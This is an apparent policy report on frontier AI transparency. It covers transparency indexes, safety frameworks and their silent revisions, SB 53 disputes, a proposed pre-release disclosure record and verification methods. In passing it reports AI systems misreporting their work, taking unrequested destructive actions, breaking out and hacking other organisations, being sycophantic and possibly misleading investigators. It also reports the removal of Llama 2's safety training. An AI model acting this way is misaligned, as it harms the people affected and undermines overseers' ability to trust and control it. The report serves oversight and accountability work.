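### Did disclosure get worse after 2024?

The index's 2025 average is far below the 2024 average of 58, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency declined, but the two numbers are hard to compare because only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The team wrote 55 new ones and altered the other 36, often to make them stricter. For example, in 2024 a company could earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even one as vague as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model for, so a company that published the same text in both years could lose the point.

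The set of companies changed too. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new to the index, and all four scored below average. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49, and the fall would be roughly half as large.

The team's way of gathering information also favoured the 2024 scores. All 14 companies in that edition submitted reports written for the index, and on average each disclosed new information on about 17 indicators. In 2025 only seven companies submitted reports, and the team had to search public sources for the other six. Mistral and Anthropic, whose scores fell by 37 and 5 points respectively, had both stopped submitting reports.

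Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The drop in participation may be the clearest sign, since changes to the indicators cannot directly explain it. Of the companies the team contacted, 14 of 19 took part in 2024, compared with 7 of 23 in 2025. One company that declined said its staff were too busy to prepare a report.

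No 2026 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index appears to have come out. Its website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), presents the December 2025 edition, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeats the finding that transparency declined in 2025. The Transparency Index therefore can't yet show whether companies disclose more now that SB 53 is in force.

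### What the safety frameworks commit companies to

A safety framework is supposed to let outsiders predict what a company will do if a test goes badly. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI examined how far twelve frameworks achieve this. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, then weighted the results. A firm promise ("we will") scored higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider").

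Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries that have had decades to develop their practices. A fairer comparison may be with what AI companies already do. A company that adopted the best-scoring passage for each criterion from across the twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median.

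The companies scored lowest in areas that an outside reader would need. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions. Hardly any described how they would find kinds of risk they had not already listed. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

SaferAI's researchers scored only the text of the frameworks, so a careless company with a long document could score higher than a careful one with a short document. A company could also earn credit for having a threshold, even if it was far too high. The researchers chose the weights themselves, and they disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

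The scores are also out of date for at least one company, because SaferAI's researchers assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies, describes the newer frameworks of five large developers as more complete in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), but says they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision-making authority.

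### Unannounced changes to safety frameworks

A reader who checks a company against its framework also needs to know when the framework has changed. xAI published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds, then removed them from the version it finalized in August 2025. According to SaferAI's researchers, Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyber abilities.

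*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often companies tell readers about such changes. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve companies' frameworks, with the accompanying changelogs and announcements, and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A change counts as material if it alters how a commitment binds the company, for instance by changing its scope, its threshold or what happens when a model crosses the threshold.

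Zhu then asked what somebody who read only the company's own account would learn. A change is *announced* if the account identifies it and its direction. It is *partially announced* if the account names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without saying what changed or in which direction. It is *silent* if the account doesn't mention it at all. This gives two rates:

- strict rate = (silent changes + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes
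- lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Suppose a company makes ten material changes. In its changelog, it explains four properly, covers three only with the line "we have updated our security commitments", and omits three. The strict rate counts both the vaguely covered and the omitted changes, so it is 6 ÷ 10, or 60%. The lenient rate counts only the omitted ones, so it is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%.

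The real results were close to this. Companies published some account of the revision for eight of the twelve pairs:

| Framework and versions | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
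| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 64% | 30% |

The other four pairs are from xAI, which published no account of its revisions, so Zhu leaves them out of the rates. If xAI's 88 material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would be about 71%. Zhu also leaves out five Anthropic revisions for which the company published a redline, a copy with every edit marked. Including those would lower the rate.

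Some of the unannounced changes were important. OpenAI's beta framework had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and OpenAI did not list the change among the twelve items in its changelog. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly by a doubling of the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024. It replaced those figures with "historical rates", while describing its capability levels as "sharpened" in the announcement.

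Of the 306 changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. If the 173 commitments that companies added are included, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. The evidence is firmer that companies announce weakenings less often than strengthenings. On the strict standard, they failed to announce 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings, and weakenings went unannounced more often in seven of the eight pairs. Zhu does not infer that companies intended to hide anything, since the people who write changelogs may be keener to describe what is new.

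The exact percentages deserve some caution. One of Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first round of coding, and Claude models did all the reliability checks. Zhu, who designed the study, settled the disputed cases, and no other human coded the changes independently. Two other Claude models agreed well with the final codes on which changes were material, but their agreement on whether a company had announced them fell below the usual minimum even for tentative conclusions. Most of those disagreements were between "announced" and "partially announced", which affects the strict rate but not the lenient one. Of the 392 changes, 165 were to Anthropic's own frameworks, so repeating the coding without its models would be useful.

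The rates also depend on what counts as one change. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

SB 53 doesn't seem to have helped so far. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% for the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made no difference. If it made none, one plausible reason is that a company can meet the duty to justify a change by explaining in general terms why it revised its framework, without listing what it revised. Zhu proposes requiring companies to provide that list.

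### Unannounced changes to released models

A model can change after its system card comes out, even if its name stays the same. The company may retrain it, rewrite the hidden instructions it receives, adjust the filters around it or send some requests to a cheaper model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API. Its 29 questions cover topics such as version names, changelogs and the link between a safety report and the model on sale.

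The nine companies averaged 44% of the available points in August 2026. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 out of 37, and Meta lowest, with 8. Seven companies published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one tested. Only two marked the safety-relevant changes in their release notes.

Published test results can be hard to match to a specific version of a model. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers can select versions by date, such as the one from 7 August 2025. OpenAI doesn't say in the card which dated version it tested, so an auditor who finds a different result can't tell whether the model has changed or the original test was wrong. DeepSeek used a single name, "deepseek-chat", for ten documented releases over nineteen months. Anthropic came closest to linking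 its results to the released model. It says that it tested the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7, although some of the dangerous-capability scores in that system card are the highest from several internal versions.

Better identification is technically possible. Replicate, a company that runs other developers' models, labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so a tester can later confirm that the version has not changed. Doing the same for a large commercial service would be harder because the instructions and filters around the model also matter. Contracts are another obstacle, since six of the nine companies have terms that forbid benchmarking or could plausibly be read as forbidding it.

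The scorecard measures whether outsiders could detect a silent update, not how often companies make one, so a company that never changed its models could still score badly. One person did the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence without rescoring it.

### Late and missing system cards

Nobody appears to have systematically tracked the delay between a model's release and the publication of its system card. The closest evidence is the transparency index's finding that only four of 13 companies published risk results when they released their 2025 flagship models. The remaining evidence is individual cases, the clearest of which involve xAI.

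In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, although it had said in its framework that it would share evaluation results. Fortune (2025) reported that the company claimed to have tested the model internally but gave no details, and that critics had already faulted other leading laboratories for delaying their reports. xAI did publish a card for a later model, Grok 4.1, in which it corrected an error in its earlier reporting.

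The practice continued after SB 53 took effect. The trade publication Forkast reported that by late July 2026, xAI, by then also known as SpaceXAI, had released Grok 4.5 with no model card, system card or safety benchmarks. Forkast later reported that a newer model still had no card, and warned that developers could not predict how it would behave in long automated tasks.

This doesn't establish that xAI broke the law. The model may fall below the computing threshold, or xAI may have published the required information under another title. If neither is true, California's attorney general could reasonably look into the case.

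Other companies had better publishing habits before the law and have kept them. Forkast notes that Anthropic has published safety documentation for every model since Claude 2. It also describes OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which reports that the model sometimes claimed to have done work it hadn't and took destructive actions nobody had asked for. On this evidence, SB 53 has not visibly changed the timing of system cards, but a few cases cannot rule out an effect, and some companies might have stopped publishing without the law.

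### Alleged violations of SB 53

The first public accusation that a developer had violated SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that at this level the framework required safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place, and breaking its own framework would violate the law.

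*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". The company said the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk was accompanied by long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said it had concluded from its tests and the judgment of internal experts that the model lacked this ability. OpenAI conceded the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the model's system card. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies.

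Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, responded that the wording did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model. Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, readers learned of it only from the card for the first model it affected. A company that can settle what its framework means in this way has less need to revise it, and Zhu's method would miss the change because it compares only framework versions.

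The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public enforcement action appears to have followed.

In August 2025, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 soon after publishing its safety policy. Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that company documents showed the release violated that policy. SB 53 was not yet in force, so the release had no consequences under that law. A similar release by a large developer today could bring a civil penalty.

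California's AI law, SB 53, still does not cover some serious incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had been involved in a breakout and a hack, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites Politico's finding that the OpenAI incident had not triggered SB 53's disclosure or enforcement rules. The public learned of the incident because OpenAI chose to publish it, and the company now supports a stricter law.

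## Which facts should be published before release?

The standard list behind a public record needs limits, because a verifier has to check every item before release and readers have to find the few that matter to them. A fact probably belongs in the public record if it passes five tests:

1. A specific reader, such as a hospital buying the model or an official overseeing it, could act on it.
2. Somebody independent of the developer could check it.
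3. It stays true long enough to matter.
4. Publishing it does little harm, whether by helping attackers or by giving away trade secrets.
5. It means the same thing for every developer, so readers can compare them.

The record should leave out any fact that nobody could act on. A fact that fails one of the other tests can often be included in a different form. For example, the record can give a range instead of an exact figure that would help a competitor, and it can date a result that may soon be out of date.

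| Candidate | Useful | Checkable | Lasting | Low harm | Comparable | Place in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version tested | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Full entry |
| Ownership and governance | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Short entry |
| Dangerous-capability results and testers' effort | Yes | Yes | Until the version or the test methods change | Totals yes, test material no | Only with the method stated | Full entry, with method |
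| Safeguard tests | Yes | Yes | Perhaps only weeks | Totals yes, attack methods no | Weakly | Dated entry |
| Outside testers, access and funding | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Full entry |
| Training data | To few readers | Mostly not | Yes | Partly | Weakly | Broad categories, overlap with the tests |
| Computing power | Mainly to officials | Yes, from company records | Loses meaning | As a range | Yes | Range |
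| Intended behaviour and values | Yes | Document yes, behaviour partly | Until revised | Yes | Weakly | Link, with a test of behaviour |
| Internal use before release | Mainly to officials | Only from inside | For months | Partly | Weakly | Two or three facts |
| Conditions of release | Yes | Yes | Until changed | Yes | Yes | Full entry |
| Past incidents | Yes | Partly | Yes | Once fixed | Above a common threshold | Serious incidents only |
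| What was not tested | Yes | Against a standard list | Yes | Mostly | Against a standard list | Full entry |

### Earlier lists

Other researchers have drawn up similar lists for other purposes. In *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers publish regular reports like those of social media companies, built on the 100 indicators of the original Foundation Model Transparency Index. They thought the better social media reports gathered the information in one place, structured it clearly and gave context. But the companies chose what to include, used different formats and often did not explain how they calculated their figures.

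When EU law began to specify what these reports must contain, platforms had to disclose facts they had little reason to volunteer. X, for example, disclosed that it had more than 2,000 content moderators whose primary language was English, and at most two each for Italian, Dutch and Polish.

Bommasani and colleagues also compared their 100 indicators with six government policies as of February 2024. The EU AI Act matched 30 indicators, the US executive order of October 2023 matched 5, and 57 indicators appeared in none of the six policies. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) included rudimentary reports of this kind a few months later, and each developer confirmed the contents of its own report. A hundred indicators are useful to researchers who study the whole industry, but many of them, such as how long the model took to develop, would make little difference to somebody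 deciding whether to buy or restrict a particular model.

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) proposed a shorter list in *AI Model Registries*. Developers would register each frontier model in a government database before deployment and confirm or update the entry twice a year. The database would hold eleven kinds of information, including the model's size, computing power, training data, security and the results of any tests the developer had run. Initially, only approved officials would see the contents, and the public could check only whether a model was registered.

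A confidential register can hold facts that would be harmful to publish, so its list can't simply be reused for a public record. Even for a confidential register, McKernon and colleagues left out the location of data centres, which could become targets for sabotage. They also left out the sources of training data, which they expected companies to strongly resist disclosing.

In 2026, Charnock and colleagues addressed the models that companies use internally, which both of these lists mostly miss. They wrote 15 questions about capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, and would split the answers between public summaries and confidential reports. None of these researchers was designing a record for a public body to check and publish before release.

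### The version and its test results

A developer may release a different version of a model from the one that was tested. In 2025 Meta submitted an "experimental" version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to LM Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Meta had tuned that version for conversational style, and it differed substantially from the model released to the public.

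In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. Under one of them, a developer should state whether it tested the version it released and which safeguards were active. If it tested only an earlier version, it should estimate how much the two differ in ability. The sample entry, for an invented model, lists two time-stamped copies, one from before the developer added its safeguards and one from after. Both are worth testing because the first shows what somebody could do after getting past the safeguards and the second shows what an ordinary user gets.

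Dangerous-capability results are probably the most important entries in the record, and also the easiest to misread. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM criteria. These were among the most detailed reports of the time, but none gave full details of elicitation (the prompts, tools, extra training and repeated tries that testers use to bring out a model's abilities). They also didn't state concretely what evidence would have disproved their conclusions.

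One virology test illustrates how much the method matters. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later used its recommended version, in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that one o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have seen no progress, when there had probably been quite a lot. (The two versions also had slightly different questions, so the answer format may not explain the whole difference, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report.)

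Published test scores also need a suitable comparison. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

The number of tries can change a result even more than the format. Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of solving a task on each independent try. A developer that allows one try would expect to report 10%, while a developer that counts any success in ten tries would expect to report about 65% (1 − 0.9^10). Google once compared its Gemini model with GPT-4 on a general knowledge test after giving Gemini 32 worked examples and prompting it to reason step by step, while GPT-4's score came from five examples and ordinary prompting. Each score in the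 record therefore needs the number of tries, the tools, the state of the safeguards, the time testers had and, if possible, a human comparison.

Publishing a total score does fairly little harm, but the test material can be dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute summarises a proposal from its Canadian counterpart that evaluators publish the purpose and method of a test but withhold hazardous datasets and details of successful attacks. McKernon and colleagues worry that even the results could help somebody choose a model to misuse. Their concern seems right for detailed results, but a total out of 300 questions adds little to what an attacker can learn by trying the released model. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that an independent body read the sensitive details and publish a statement.

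Safeguard tests measure how often attackers get past the safeguards against misuse. The results matter most when a release depends on those safeguards, for instance when the model can help with biological weapons and only a filter stops it from doing so. The record can give the number of attempts and successes without describing how the attacks worked.

Test results from different developers are hard to compare because they depend on who attacked the system and for how long. David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A less skilled tester with one afternoon might have found none, which would have made the systems look more secure. Published results should therefore include the attackers' expertise and the time they spent. They should also include the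 test date, since somebody may discover a new attack a week later.

### The outside testers and their terms

Readers have good reason to ask who ran a test, because third-party evaluations often produce substantially lower scores than the developers' own, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. But the developer usually sets the terms for outside evaluators too. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes independent evaluation as dependent on the goodwill of a few companies, some of which have reportedly limited what evaluators could learn about their models. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their companies with "employee-like" privileges. This may greatly improve access, though the companies can presumably still decide whom to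 admit.

The FrontierMath case, which the California Report mentioned briefly, shows why the entry should disclose who had access to a benchmark as well as who funded it. OpenAI paid for the development of this mathematics benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this, and the funding became public only on the day that OpenAI announced o3's score. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, acknowledges in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that its first announcement named the partnership but did not explain who owned the data or could see it. The score may still have been accurate, but readers could not have judged it from "funded by OpenAI" alone, because access to the answers mattered at least as much as the money.

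*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators should, at a minimum, keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and not accept payment that depends on the result. A verifier can confirm most of this from a contract, and the answers mean the same thing for every company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that many experts in the field own equity in frontier developers, so the entry should also list shareholdings. Excluding all of them might leave too few testers, so disclosure is probably more practical.

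### Training data, computing power and the three disclosure gaps

Training data is the subject on which lawmakers have required the most disclosure, and it does poorly on the five tests. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, explain why by identifying three gaps, or "disclosure fallacies":

- The specification gap is the difference between what a law requires companies to disclose and what its aim needs.
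- The enforcement gap is the difference between what the law requires and what anyone makes companies do, including whether their statements are accurate.
- The impact gap is the difference between accurate disclosure and a real change in how companies behave or what the public understands.

California's training-data law, AB 2013, is the main example. A developer must disclose whether its datasets include personal information and whether they include material protected by copyright, trademark or patent. A developer that trained a model on much of the web would almost certainly have to answer yes to both questions, and so would its competitors. A novelist can't learn from these answers whether a company used a particular book.

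The novelist needs a lookup service that takes a text and returns yes or no. Shen and colleagues call this "membership access" and say that no current policy mandates it. A lookup could miss a translation or a close paraphrase, and somebody would need access to the training data to check its answers. But it would at least address the question that the law was supposed to help with.

AB 2013 also names no agency to enforce it, so the attorney general would probably have to rely on a general unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A full disclosure could help a copyright owner sue for much more, so a company may decide that staying vague is cheaper.

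Food labels, a common model for AI disclosure, have also been inaccurate. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content, but it then stopped checking labels this way.

Even accurate labels may have little effect. If every good model depends on copyrighted text, a customer who objects has no alternative. Companies can also respond by disclosing too much. After US law required food labels to list sesame, manufacturers listed it on more products, because over-reporting it was less risky than leaving it out.

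The record needs only a short entry on training data, covering the broad categories, the date collection ended and whether the data includes users' conversations. It can link to the longer summary that EU law requires. The number of test questions that also appear in the training data deserves more attention, and no company in the 2025 Transparency Index disclosed it. A verifier with access to the data could search for the questions, but a search for exact wording would miss paraphrases.

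The amount of computing power used in training helps officials decide whether a law applies, but it is much less useful to a customer. It also becomes a worse guide to a model's ability as training methods improve. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given standard halves every eight or nine months. At that rate, a developer could match a model 24 to 27 months later with about an eighth of the original computing power. Later training can also change what a model does while using far less computing power than the initial run. Publishing a range, such as 10^26 to 10^27 operations, gives officials enough information and reveals less to competitors than an exact figure would.

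### Intended behaviour and values

Developers also decide how a model should behave, including what it refuses to do and how it handles political questions. The America First Policy Institute's *AI Transparency*, a brief from a conservative US think tank, argues that Congress should require the largest developers to publish these decisions in a "system specification". The brief also argues that the government should not "dictate where AI companies set the ideological dial". With these specifications, customers could compare companies, and courts could check whether a product did what the company promised.

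Even people who disagree with the think tank about which way AI models lean have reason to support publication. In August 2025, a whistleblower leaked to Reuters a 200-page internal Meta specification that allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta removed the relevant sections only after journalists asked about them. Publication before release would have let parents and officials object earlier, or might have discouraged Meta from writing the rule.

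The obvious objection is that a model may not follow the document. The America First Policy Institute concedes that the documents companies now publish lack the detail needed to check whether it does. *SpecEval* (2025) nonetheless reports an audit of 16 models from six companies against their developers' documents, using language models as judges. Anthropic's models did best, and its Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed the company's document 84% of the time on average. The paper also cites an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o more sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree with users), contrary to OpenAI's specification.

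A document may also fail to settle what the model should do. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) used more than 300,000 generated requests that each forced a choice between two values. At least one pair of models disagreed significantly on over 220,000 of them, and most of the models diverged substantially on over 70,000. The paper linked high disagreement to problems in OpenAI's specification. This suggests that two models could claim to follow the same principles and still treat users quite differently, although the requests were deliberately difficult and the rates do not describe ordinary conversations.

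None of this is a good reason to keep the documents secret. If a document is published, readers can complain when the model departs from it. Without the document, they may not even know that the behaviour was unintended. But the record should also show the results of a test of the model's behaviour next to the link to the document. The verifier should test the model only against what its own developer promised, to avoid prescribing values indirectly. The resulting percentages would not be a fair way to rank companies, because a vague document is easier to follow than a demanding one.

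### What the company did before release, and what happened earlier

Companies often use a model internally for months before they sell it. Charnock and colleagues are most concerned with models that do work such as writing training code, generating training data or testing other models, because a faulty model could affect its successors. They would give priority to four of their 15 questions:

- What worrying behaviour does the company monitor, and what would it do on finding some?
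- How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safety mitigations does it have for internal use?
- What share of changes to the training system does a human expert review, and how?

Only some of this information belongs in a record of a single release. Internal use continues between releases, so Charnock and colleagues prefer separate reports at least every 90 days, and sooner if something important changes. Publishing everything could also do harm. Companies may hurry to catch up if they learn how much a competitor has automated, and may stop looking for problems of their own if they have to publish what they find.

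The answers are also hard to check from outside. But inside access is possible, since METR has carried out a joint assessment in which four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let it examine the strongest models they were using internally. For the release record, it seems enough to state when internal use of the model being released began, what work it did and how much of that work people reviewed.

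Ownership and governance are easier. Company filings show who controls most developers, and a government buyer or an investor may need to know. The governance entry should describe actual powers, such as whether the board can stop a release, because almost any company can truthfully say it has a safety committee.

Conditions of release include who may use the model, which safeguards customers must leave on and whether the developer is posting the model's files online. The developer can't withdraw the files after posting them. McKernon and colleagues describe an experiment called BadLlama in which researchers easily removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2, whose files were public. A strong result on a safeguard test would mean very little for such a model, so readers need to see the test result and whether the files will be public together.

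Past incidents can reveal problems that no test covered. The America First Policy Institute cites a lawsuit over the suicide of a 16-year-old who had talked at length with ChatGPT. According to the suit, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm, and the company took no further action. The figure became public only because the plaintiffs' lawyers obtained it.

But a simple count of incidents would favour companies that don't look for them. Bommasani and colleagues note a similar problem on social media, where the number of violations a platform detects can be far below the true number. Some platforms therefore have people review a random sample of posts. Until AI companies do something comparable, the record should list only incidents above a common threshold of severity, because these are harder to miss or conceal.

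### What was not tested

Missing results need their own entry. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting tests, includes questions about whether anyone ran a test on an earlier version without reporting it, and what legal or strategic reasons limited publication. Bommasani and colleagues propose that developers keep every field in the report and explain any they leave blank. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-4 when it said it was withholding the model's size and training data for competitive and safety reasons.

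The entry for tests a company did not run should be based on a standard list, because nobody can list everything that was not tested. With a standard list, a verifier can confirm each gap and readers can compare gaps across developers. The record should also show how long the company had to study the results before deciding to release, which is another of the STREAM criteria. A company that releases a system the day after testing ends may have run every test but learned little from the results.

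### A record for an invented model

The company, model and figures below are invented. "Statement" marks an entry that is based on the developer's word. The record has no overall grade because the right decision depends on what the reader wants to do with the model.

**Osprey 3, from Calder Labs. Entry published 8 March 2027, for release on 15 March 2027.**

| Item | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
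| Version | Build 0227, the same build that customers will receive | Checked |
| Developer | Founders hold 58% of votes; a cloud company owns 21% of shares. The chief executive decides on releases, and the board can stop them | Checked |
| Conditions of release | Chat service and API only; no model files. The biology filter stays on for everyone except approved laboratories | Checked |
| Biology test | 138 of 300 laboratory questions correct (46%); human experts averaged 31%. Safeguards off, one try per question, 15 days of testing | Checked |
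| Cyber test | 12 of 40 tasks completed; no human comparison. Safeguards off, up to 10 tries per task, 5 days of testing | Checked |
| Biology safeguards | 0 successful bypasses in 300 attempts. Six specialists, 10 days, February 2027, in English | Checked |
| Outside testers | A government institute, unpaid, with safeguards off; a private laboratory, paid a fixed fee by Calder, with API access only. Both could publish without Calder's approval | Checked |
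| Training data | Public web pages, licensed books and news, and users' chats unless they opted out; collection ended October 2026 | Statement |
| Test questions found in training data | 6 of 300 in biology; none of the 40 cyber tasks | Checked |
| Computing power | Between 10^26 and 10^27 operations | Checked |
| Intended behaviour | Calder's behaviour document, version 5 (link). The model followed it in 870 of 1,000 test conversations | Checked |
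| Internal use | Since December 2026, for writing code and preparing training data. People reviewed 40% of its changes to the training system | Statement |
| Serious incidents, past 12 months | One. In August 2026 an agent running on Osprey 2 deleted a customer's database; Calder has since restricted what agents can delete | Checked |
| Not tested | Persuasion; several agents working together; safeguards in languages other than English. Reason given: lack of time | Checked against the standard list |
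| Time to study results | 4 days between the last test and the decision to release | Checked |

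## How can those facts be verified before release?

Thirteen of the fifteen entries in the record for the fictional Osprey 3 are marked "checked". That could mean somebody glanced at a contract or spent weeks trying to break a filter. Readers need to know which, because quick checks miss most of the ways a company can be wrong about its own model.

### From a signature to an independent test

The easiest check is a statement signed by a named executive, with a penalty if it is false. It takes a day or so and requires no access to the company's systems. Signing makes the executive responsible for the statement, which gives them a reason to question colleagues first. But the executive may still be lying or misinformed, and the penalty is a weak deterrent if a lie is unlikely to be caught. Suppose a false entry spares Calder Labs, Osprey's developer, a delay that would cost $2 million. If the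 penalty is $1 million and the chance of detection is one in ten, the expected penalty is $100,000, far less than the gain from lying. Signed statements are best kept for facts that nobody can check in the time available, such as Calder's description of its training data.

In a document review, the verifier reads what the company has written, such as test reports, contracts, the safety framework and the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. This takes days or a few weeks, and for some entries it is enough. A contract shows whether an outside tester was free to publish, and a shareholder register shows who owns the company. Comparing documents can also expose contradictions, such as when the framework requires a test with safeguards off and the test report describes one with safeguards on. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions a case in which METR, the nonprofit evaluator, read an unredacted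 safety document and could then comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. A document review can't establish whether staff did what the documents describe.

To check those facts, the verifier has to interview staff and inspect internal records, including raw test outputs, logs of computing use and transcripts of what the model did. Logs can show that Calder ran its biology test five times and reported the best result. This usually takes weeks or months, and it only works if the company hands over all the relevant records. Even a company that is trying to find everything may miss something. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026)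 explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff found those transcripts in August while gathering files for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

METR also investigated the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), the work took six days instead of the planned two and used about $400,000 of computing credits. The records covered about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages, too many for anyone to read unaided, so METR had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read them. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them.

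A verifier can also repeat the developer's tests. This catches miscounting, selective reporting of favourable runs, and results from a different version of the model. The verifier needs the questions, prompts, code and grading rules, which developers rarely publish. Repeating a test also takes about as long as the original, so a verifier with a few weeks would probably repeat only a sample.

A repeat of the test will seldom give exactly the same score. Calder reported that Osprey answered 138 of 300 biology questions correctly, or 46%. If the verifier uses 300 new questions of the same difficulty, chance alone can move the score by 8 percentage points either way. The standard error of one score is √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 300), or 2.9 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error √2 times as large, or 4.1 points, and about 95% of differences fall within twice that. A repeat score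 of 125 (42%) would be consistent with Calder's claim, while a score of 180 (60%) would need explaining. If the verifier uses the original questions, the two scores should agree more closely.

Repeating a test successfully doesn't show that the test was any good. If Calder's prompts were weak, a verifier that reuses them will get the same low score. To find out whether they were weak, the verifier has to design its own tests and have enough access to run them properly. *Frontier AI Auditing* distinguishes three depths of access. Black-box access lets testers send requests and read the replies. Grey-box access adds information such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access lets testers examine the model's internal activity. At any depth, testers also need a version of the model with its safeguards off.

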